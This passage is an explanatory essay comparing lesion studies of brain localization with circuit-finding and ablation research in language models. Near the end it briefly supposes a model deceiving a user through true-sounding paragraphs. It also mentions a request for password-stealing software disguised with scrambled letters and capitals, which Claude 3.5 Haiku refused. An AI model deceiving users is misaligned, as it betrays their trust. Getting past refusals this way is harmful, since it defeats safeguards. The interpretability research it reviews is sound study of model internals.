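- **Mass action** means that when part of such an area is destroyed, performance falls according to how much tissue is lost, not which tissue.

Both principles apply within the area that serves a given function, which might be the whole cortex for one function and a small region for another. Later writers often describe a stronger view. For example, *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) defines equipotentiality as the capacity of intact cortex to take over any function from an injured region.

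Lashley's evidence came mostly from maze experiments. In the 1929 experiments, rats with lesions in various parts of the cortex learned mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. The correlation between the size of a rat's lesion and the number of errors it made was 0.30 for the simplest maze, 0.65 for the next and 0.86 for the hardest. The difficulty of the three mazes was in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for normal rats and 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for rats with lesions, so brain damage made the harder mazes disproportionately more difficult.

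In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), Lashley and Wiley reported a larger experiment, with 127 operated rats and 60 normal ones. They divided the rats among four mazes with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, all built to the same plan. Each rat ran five trials a day until it made ten runs in a row without an error or reached 150 runs. Nearly all the rats then trained for up to 100 runs on a fifth maze, which allowed a comparison across the groups. A device in the floor recorded the errors, and whoever reconstructed a rat's lesion did not know that rat's score.

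On average the operated rats had lost 20 to 25 percent of their cortex, and they made between 7 and 17 times as many errors as normal rats. Correlations between lesion size and errors averaged 0.72. The averages for the fifth maze rose steadily:

| Share of cortex destroyed | Average errors |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |

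Lashley and Wiley fitted these results with the curve E = 38.39·e^(0.0698L), where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. On this curve, errors double with every ten percentage points of cortex lost. In earlier experiments, lesions smaller than about 15 percent had seemed to do little harm, but the larger sample showed no sign of such a threshold.

The evidence that location did not matter was weaker. Lashley and Wiley admitted that the groups Lashley compared in 1929 overlapped because many lesions extended into several areas. They therefore selected rats whose damage lay mostly in one area and averaged about 16 percent of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor, touch or visual areas made roughly 155 to 175 errors, but rats with damage to the auditory area made only 92. Ptak and colleagues also cite Thomas, who later reanalysed some of Lashley's data and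 found that damage to the parietal cortex impaired maze performance whatever the size of the lesion.

Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, called the specialization of the cortex "an indisputable fact". When he trained rats to choose between a bright and a dark alley, only damage to the visual cortex abolished the habit. The rats could still see brightness and relearn the habit, and the amount of practice they needed was closely proportional to the size of the lesion. The habit therefore depended on one area (localization), but the amount of damage within that area also mattered (mass action).

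### Why a maze might hide specialized areas

Critics such as the psychologist Walter Hunter explained the maze results differently. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell, hearing and the feel of its own movements. No single lesion removes all of these cues, but a larger lesion removes more of them.

A hypothetical case shows how this could produce mass action without equipotentiality. Suppose the cortex has four regions of equal size, each supplying a different cue, and errors double with each cue a rat loses. A rat that makes 30 errors when intact will make 60 after losing any one region and 120 after losing any two. The number of errors will depend only on the size of the lesion, not its location, even though each region is completely specialized. Errors will also rise exponentially, as in Lashley and Wiley's results. Damage to a region whose cue helps less than the others will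 do less harm, which might explain why the rats with auditory lesions did better.

Lashley answered that blinding trained rats did not affect their performance in the maze, but removing the visual cortex abolished the maze habit even in rats that had been blind throughout training. These rats could not have been relying on sight, so their visual cortex must have contributed something else. The sensory explanation is therefore incomplete, but that does not make the whole cortex equipotential, because visual cortex could have one specialized role in sight and another in finding a route.

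Damage below the cortex might also have contributed. Lashley and Wiley checked this by excluding rats with significant deeper injuries, and the correlations fell only slightly. However, they kept rats with slight degeneration in the hippocampus, which later researchers found to be important for navigation.

In 1950 Lashley summed up his search for the engram, the physical trace of a memory. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex. This is a much weaker claim than saying they are distributed throughout the brain. Maze learning was also a poor test of the stronger claim, because a rat can solve a maze in many ways.

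### The evidence for specialized areas

While Lashley was working with rats, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield was stimulating the brains of awake patients during surgery. In 1937 he and Edwin Boldrey published a map of the strips of cortex where stimulation moved a part of the body or caused a sensation in it. The sites were arranged in roughly the same order as the body parts, with large areas for the hands and face. Penfield summarized the map in the homunculus, a distorted human figure that still appears in textbooks.

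The homunculus suggests sharper boundaries than the brain has. Nazarova and Blagovechtchenski point out that some neurons in motor cortex connect to the motor neurons of several muscles, even muscles in different segments of a limb. Lashley had reported that a site that moved an animal's fingers on one day could move its shoulder a week later. A surgeon can still use the map to avoid paralysing a patient's hand, but that doesn't mean each point controls one muscle.

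The case of Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., showed a difference between kinds of memory that Lashley's maze experiments had tested together. In 1953 a surgeon treated H.M.'s epilepsy by removing the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could hold a conversation and remember much of his childhood, but he could not form lasting memories of new events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before. Forming lasting memories of events thus depended on the removed tissue, but learning this skill did not. H.M. kept many old memories, so his case did not show where the brain stores them and is compatible with Lashley's conclusion of 1950.

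In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Many neurons responded to a bar or edge at one position in the visual field, but only when it was tilted at a particular angle. Neurons that responded to similar angles lay close together. This localization was much finer than any lesion could have revealed, but each neuron's function was also far narrower than "vision", because a neuron that detects edges cannot recognise anything by itself. The curve detectors that Olah's group later found in an image classifier resemble these neurons.

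Localization has also held up for some more complex abilities. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues used brain scans to identify the fusiform face area. In 2006 Doris Tsao and her colleagues recorded from a similar area in monkeys and found that 97 percent of the neurons that responded to images were selective for faces. Later, when doctors electrically stimulated the face area in an epilepsy patient's brain, he said that the face of the person in front of him had changed, while other objects looked much the same. Face-selective activity may also carry information about other things, as in Prince and colleagues' results on houses and chairs, but the stimulation primarily affected how the patient saw faces.

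Language depends on a network of several separate brain areas, each quite selective for language. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues located the network in each volunteer individually by finding areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. These areas lie in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, and respond little to arithmetic or music. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, so arithmetic evidently does not require the network.

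### Recording from nearly everywhere at once

Most of these studies tested a region chosen in advance, so they could easily miss the same signal elsewhere. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among neuroscience groups, avoided this by sampling nearly the whole brain during one task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The researchers inserted thin electrode probes 699 times, following a grid, and recorded 621,733 units across 279 brain areas. A unit is an electrical signal that may come from one neuron or several. Of these units, 75,708 were clearly single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those, from 201 regions.

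On each trial a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to move it to the centre. The pattern varied in contrast and was invisible on some trials. It appeared on one side 80 percent of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. A mouse could therefore do better than chance on invisible trials by learning which side was currently more likely. Mice chose correctly on about 59 percent of these trials and on 81 percent of trials overall.

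How far a signal spread depended on what it represented. In the first 100 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, only 0.5 percent of neurons distinguished left from right when the researchers held the mouse's choice and other variables constant. Even in visual areas, the figure was at most about 10 percent, perhaps because many neurons responded to other parts of the visual field. But when the researchers pooled the neurons in each region, they found a difference between left and right in 104 regions. Primary visual cortex responded after about 42 milliseconds, while several regions in the midbrain and hindbrain took 100 to 120.

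Activity related to the mouse's choice was more widespread. About 4 percent of neurons, including many in the hindbrain and cerebellum, fired differently for left and right choices in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. The researchers could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions, and the recent delivery of a reward from nearly all 201. The reward signal may largely reflect the mouse's movements as it licked up the water.

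In a companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) examined the mouse's expectation about where the pattern would appear. They calculated the best estimate a mouse could form from earlier trials and tried to decode it from brain activity before the pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions (30.2 percent). At their statistical threshold, chance would produce about 12 successes. When they combined these electrode recordings with calcium imaging of the cortex and applied a stricter threshold, 58 regions remained (24.0 percent). These included the first stages of the visual system as well as regions for decisions and movement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that expectation enters only at the final decision. On trials with no visible pattern, the decoded expectation also predicted which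 way the mouse would turn the wheel.

A signal can be widespread and still much stronger in some places than in others. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, recorded more than 50,000 neurons while mice licked to the left or right, and used video of the mice to predict each neuron's activity. The video explained 17.6 percent of the variation in neural activity in the medulla but only 10.4 percent in the midbrain. Timing also differed between areas. Activity in the medulla tended to match movements that came slightly later, as you would expect if it helped produce them, whereas activity that follows a movement may be sensory feedback from it.

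### Decodable does not mean used

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. This conclusion is stronger than recordings can support. They acknowledge that they could not determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision. They also note that in earlier studies, silencing regions that seemed involved in decisions had little effect on behaviour. Other regions may have compensated, or the silenced regions may have carried a signal that the animal did not need.

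Some signals may also represent something other than what they appear to. Because the mice chose correctly on 81 percent of trials, a decoder could identify the side of the pattern 81 percent of the time from a region that carried only the upcoming choice, even if that region received no visual information. The decoding analysis did not correct for this, though the analyses of single neurons and pooled activity did. Findling and colleagues face a similar problem with their imaging data. They detected the mouse's expectation in every region they imaged, but they imaged the outer layers of the cortex, where some of the signal may have come from incoming fibres whose cell bodies lie elsewhere.

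Even so, these recordings are evidence against one simple form of localization, in which information about a decision stays within a short chain of regions. They cannot show whether a few regions are necessary for the decision, because testing that requires intervention.

### What remains in dispute

In human neuroscience, the argument is now mostly about how common specialization is. In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) call for researchers to embrace "anti-localizationism". They argue that most brain areas take part in several kinds of task, that different brain systems can support the same ability (called degeneracy), and that an area's function depends on the state of the rest of the brain. They also blame some reports of localized function on a common statistical method, which tests each small piece of the brain separately and reports only those that pass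 a strict threshold. If a task strongly activates one area and weakly activates fifty others, a small study may detect only the first and report a localized function.

This is a good reason to distrust a map that shows one bright spot. The spot may still be important, since an area with a much stronger response may have a different role from areas with weak ones. Noble and colleagues also reject equipotentiality and expect more specialized circuits for basic sensory and automatic processes.

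Defenders of specialization, including Kanwisher, object to a different statistical practice, which is averaging data across many brains. The same area lies in a slightly different place in each person, so averaging can merge two neighbouring specialized areas into one that seems to serve many functions. When Fedorenko, Kanwisher and John Duncan examined Broca's area in individual volunteers, they found a part that responded selectively to language beside another that responded to many kinds of difficult task. Averaging across people could easily have made the whole of Broca's area look general-purpose. The second part is general-purpose, however, and Kanwisher accepts that the brain contains both kinds of area.

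Lashley wrote in 1930 that the degree of localization varies from one function to another, and neither side now disputes this. Whether a function counts as localized also depends on how finely one divides the brain. In most people, language is in the left hemisphere. But it is wrong to say that language is in Broca's area, because the language network also includes areas in the temporal lobe, and part of Broca's area isn't specialized for language. One part of Broca's area does, however, respond much more to sentences than to sums.

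## Circuits found in language models

Researchers can remove any part of a language model, put it back and run the same sentence again. They have used this method to trace circuits for several behaviours, and these circuits are the best evidence that some behaviours depend on a small set of parts.

### Induction heads

The simplest of these circuits continues a pattern from earlier in a text. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also contains the information that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", the head in the later layer, called the induction head, attends to that position and raises the score of the token there, "Sally". The same pair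 of heads works for any two tokens, even random ones.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Removing the heads from small models eliminated much of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, but many of the measurements changed smoothly with model size, which suggested that the mechanism was the same.

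*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation experiment on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest did much worse than before but still beat chance, so other parts of it could do some of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

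### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a longer circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The researchers knew of no larger attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Each prompt stopped just before a name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should add the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

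The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal from one head to one later part of the model with the signal it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Mary". In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

1. **Finding the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads provide the same signal by another route. An earlier head has marked "went" as the token that follows "John", and the induction heads attend to "went".
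2. **Suppressing it.** At the last word, "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence. Their output changes where the heads in the next step attend, steering them away from "John".
3. **Copying the other name.** Also at "to", three name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of whatever name they attend to.

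Two other heads lower the score of "Mary", perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes. Eight backup heads take over the copying if someone removes the name movers. The whole circuit has 26 heads.

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The average difference for the whole model was 3.56. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The difference fell by 0.46, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

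This score does not cover much of what the model needs for the task. The averages preserve whatever is constant across the sentences, such as their grammar, and the researchers left all the MLP blocks in place. The model could not do the task when every MLP block after the first layer was removed. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small selects one of two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

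A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. A version with only 13 heads, without the backup heads and the two that lower the score of "Mary", came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model had the same effect. It did when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the worst combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original 3.56.

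Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

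### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuits made of finer parts than attention heads, in a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

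1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations it learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute. The one for Haiku had up to 30 million features.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks and run a prompt. Add back whatever it gets wrong as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The substitute then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
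3. Connect the active features. The strength of a connection is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input.
4. Discard features and connections that barely affect the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Then group similar features by hand.

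The graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same answer in a different way, so the researchers test the graph by intervening on the original model.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku itself, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model completed the Dallas prompt with "Sacramento". Haiku therefore uses an intermediate step that represents the state, although the graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

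Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason for the failures was that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues tried the sentence about Aunt Sally on Haiku, the graph showed that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why the model attended to it, which is what an induction head explains. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

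### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers built transcoders and sparse autoencoders because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

Researchers looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce this preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost abolished it. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders over neurons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed. Measuring each neuron before this mixing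 made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Relevance patching, a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

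The match between two different models is striking, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found. The interventions are stronger evidence because they could have failed. The result also somewhat supports Cammarata's expectation that most neurons have one main function. Neurons have a practical advantage over autoencoder features because retraining the autoencoder does not change them.

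A circuit also includes connections, which are far more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Researchers have often scored circuits in their own ways, which makes results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the models, the tasks and the altered prompts that supply replacement activations. It defines faithfulness as

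f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer to the altered prompt, and "empty" means that every component has its replacement activation. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then f = (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Each method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark then measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One of its summary scores is the area between this curve and 1, so a method scores 0 if its circuits match the model at every size. The table gives this score for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two rows use results from Mueller and colleagues, and the third uses results from Arora and colleagues. Integrated gradients, like relevance patching, estimates the importance of all connections at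 once instead of patching them one by one.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Relevance patching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both methods do far better than chance on every task. They are nearly perfect on the two tasks that interpretability researchers had already studied extensively, and worse on the multiple-choice questions, which Mueller and colleagues added because hardly anyone had studied them. A small circuit seems to explain more of the model's behaviour on the narrow tasks, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, Llama 3.1 answers only 79% of the hard science questions correctly.

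A method can score highly without finding the right connections. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task and tested how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the model's other connections. The best method scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The benchmark cannot show whether different models use the same algorithm, because two unrelated circuits can have equal scores. Other evidence is mixed. Induction heads and the steps in the Dallas example recur in models of different sizes. But in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name.

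### Circuits that change with the method

The scoring method also affects which parts end up in a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using both integrated gradients and relevance patching. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

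These circuits were not specific to their tasks either. Removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more with relevance patching. This is probably because circuits for different tasks contain mostly the same MLP blocks. A circuit can therefore be necessary for arithmetic even if it does nothing specific to arithmetic.

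When Li and Subramani used individual neurons instead, the circuits became specific but varied from one example to the next. They selected the top 10% of neurons on each example, and only about 4% of those recurred in at least half of the task's examples. The top 10% is 23,000 to 35,000 neurons in these models, so the recurring 4% is still around a thousand, and removing those neurons badly damaged performance. This result is compatible with the finding that 200 neurons sufficed for subject-verb agreement if a task has a modest core of shared neurons and a much larger set that depends on the particular words.

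Even the meaning of faithfulness depends on the researcher's choices. Mueller and colleagues point out that the altered prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces "Mary" with a random name, the circuit explains how the model prefers "Mary" to that name, not how it produces "Mary". Researchers can compare methods by using the same altered prompts for each, but this doesn't show that those prompts are the right ones.

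### One task, several mechanisms

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many examples of a task, assuming that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a circuit can be faithful even when it combines separate mechanisms for different examples. They mixed arithmetic problems with a task about boxes, in which the model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must identify what box D contains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two tasks depend on different mechanisms. A single circuit found from the mixture still scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

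They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They varied a task's wording, complexity or subject matter and tested whether the circuit for one version worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but 0.27 on the eighth.

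Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms. If a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two, but the circuit for two doesn't work for three, the larger circuit may contain the smaller one. Even the seven pairs shared many connections, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with less than 0.03 for two random selections of the same size. The versions may therefore use variations on one mechanism.

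Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a separate circuit for every group. In the seven clearest cases, this put the two versions into different groups. For subtler differences, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can separate sharply different mechanisms, but a researcher could not use it to show that a task has only one mechanism.

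### Whether the successes are typical

Wang and colleagues chose the indirect object task partly because a simple algorithm solves it. Researchers who choose tasks this way will find small circuits more often than if they sampled from everything a model does. Wang and colleagues defend the choice by comparing the task to model organisms in biology, which teach researchers about more than one species. This is a good argument for using such tasks to learn what kinds of parts models have, and induction heads were indeed found widely. It is a weaker argument that broad behaviours have small circuits, because researchers excluded those behaviours when choosing what to study.

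The closest estimate of a success rate comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of prompts. That is a lower standard than a complete explanation, and they call their published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". The other three quarters do not show that those behaviours lack circuits, since the method could not explain attention at all. The method also struggles with unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and capitals, Haiku refused, but error nodes filled the graph so completely that they couldn't trace why.

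Even the circuits that researchers have identified are less compact than their diagrams show. Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding was the complexity behind simple answers, and that a faithful description seems to require an overwhelmingly large graph. The 100,000 connections for subject-verb agreement are another example of this complexity. Researchers can identify parts of these circuits and use them to change the output, but even a small set of important parts can interact in too many ways for a person to follow.

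Nearly all of these tasks also end in a single token with an obvious alternative, such as "Mary" instead of "John" or "has" instead of "have". A model that deceives a user might do so over several paragraphs in which every sentence is true. To find a circuit for this kind of deception, a researcher would have to choose which tokens to score and write an honest version of the conversation for comparison, and different choices could lead to different circuits.

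## What removing a part shows

Lesions in brains and ablations in language models support the same kind of argument. A researcher removes a part, P, and finds that a behaviour, B, disappears. She concludes that P performs some function, F, that the behaviour requires. The argument has three premises:

1. Removing P abolishes B.
2. The removal changed nothing else that matters.
3. B measures F.

For Broca, P was part of the left frontal lobe, B was saying more than a few words, and F was producing speech. For someone studying a language model, P might be a dozen neurons, B might be choosing Paris as the capital of France, and F might be retrieving capitals.

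Jackson objected to this argument, warning that localizing a symptom does not localize a function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for neural networks. An intervention can show that a part is causally relevant (changing it changes the behaviour) without showing its causal role (what the part does). For example, unplugging a radio silences it, even though the plug doesn't produce the music.

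Even the premise that removing P abolishes B is often only roughly true. In one sample of patients, nine had damage to MT, an area of visual cortex that neuroscientists associate with seeing motion, but only four of them had trouble perceiving motion. Another 21 patients had trouble perceiving motion without any damage to MT. Some of the nine may have kept a working part of the area, since strokes and injuries rarely destroy exactly one region. Researchers who study language models can remove a part completely, but they usually report a lower score rather than the loss of a behaviour.

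### Parts that many behaviours need

Neuroscientists seldom know the true function of the part they remove, so they can't check whether they have inferred it correctly. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of inference on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, which has 3,510 transistors (electrical switches). A virtually identical chip ran Atari's video game console, so they treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

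Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and none is specific to a game. The usual reasoning would still call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" if removing it stopped only that game. Suppose that only Donkey Kong's program uses a certain kind of subtraction while starting up. Removing a transistor needed for that subtraction would stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games, but it would also stop an accounting program that subtracts in the same way.

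The mistake is to assume that B measures F. Starting a game takes many operations, so a game's failure to start does not show which operation the chip has lost. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from their lesions if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They add that finding a behaviour that engages only one aspect of the brain is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

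This result is less surprising because the chip is a general-purpose machine. The games differ in the program held in its memory, which Jonas and Kording did not damage. Brains and language models store what they have learned in their connections, so they could have parts that serve one behaviour. Jonas and Kording say that a large mammalian brain is far more specialized than the chip. Still, a researcher could not have told from the lesion results alone which kind of system she was studying.

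In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a similarly misleading group of neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other letter, and selected 12 neurons that seemed to contribute most to it. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased questions and on ten new questions, where it fell by 24 percent.

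Yavuz then tested whether the 12 neurons help to retrieve capitals by replacing their activations with the values they had on other capital questions. If the neurons had carried the answer, values from a question with a different answer should have reduced the margin. The margin barely changed, even when the values came from questions where the other letter was correct. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference from their average of only 0.12.

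The model's answer therefore depended on a nearly constant signal from the neurons, which contained no detectable information about any particular capital. The neurons might still help the model recognise that a question is about capitals, or that the answer must be a letter. Yavuz compared capital questions only with each other, so the experiment could not detect a signal that all of them share.

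### Effects on distant parts

The premise that the removal changed nothing else is hard to satisfy when parts are connected. In 1914 the Zurich neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term "diaschisis" for changes in the brain far from the site of an injury. Finger, Koehler and Jagella, in *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis*, describe his theory as one of "neural depression" in structures that have lost their inputs from the damaged area. If region 1 normally excites region 2, destroying region 1 leaves region 2 intact but less active. The patient may lose abilities that belong to region 2 and regain them once region 2 has adjusted, although region 1 is still gone.

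Von Monakow used the idea of diaschisis to explain why patients recover, and why some become paralysed on the same side of the body as the brain injury, even though each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side. In *Diaschisis*, Carrera and Tononi (2014) write that the first brain imaging studies, in the late 1970s, only partly confirmed that diaschisis matters for patients' symptoms. They argue that more recent studies have made it central to understanding how the brain works.

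In *Focal neocortical lesions impair distant neuronal information processing*, Wahlbom, Enander and colleagues (2019) found that damage to one part of the cortex impaired information processing in single neurons far from it. They stimulated one digit of an anaesthetized rat's forepaw with eight patterns of electrical pulses and recorded from the part of the cortex that processes touch, before and after causing a small stroke in a distant part. Their accuracy in identifying the pattern from a single neuron's activity fell from 30.9 to 24.2 percent across 22 neurons, where chance was about 6 percent. The neurons fired about as often as before, so counting their impulses would have missed the change.

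Wahlbom and colleagues suggest that even basic processing of touch depends on a network spread widely across the cortex. But they recorded in the hours after a stroke, so the effect could have been temporary.

Experiments that Otchy, Ölveczky and their colleagues published in 2015 show why timing matters. Male zebra finches learn a courtship song, and a small brain region called Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, that helps control singing. When the researchers temporarily silenced Nif, the song immediately broke down. After they destroyed Nif, the song recovered by itself. *Lesions in a songbird vocal circuit increase variability in song syntax*, a later study of finches, reports that the disturbance lasted about two days. In the experiments on rats, temporarily silencing motor cortex likewise severely disrupted a learned pattern of movement that rats recover after permanent damage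 to the same area.

The silencing experiment alone would have suggested that Nif is essential for producing the song, but the birds could evidently sing without it. Recordings from HVC helped explain the difference. Silencing Nif also disrupted activity in HVC, but after a permanent lesion that activity returned to normal over the same few days as the song. HVC had apparently adjusted to the loss of input. The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* quotes Tononi, who was not involved, as saying that researchers could have suspected such an effect but that nobody had shown it so explicitly.

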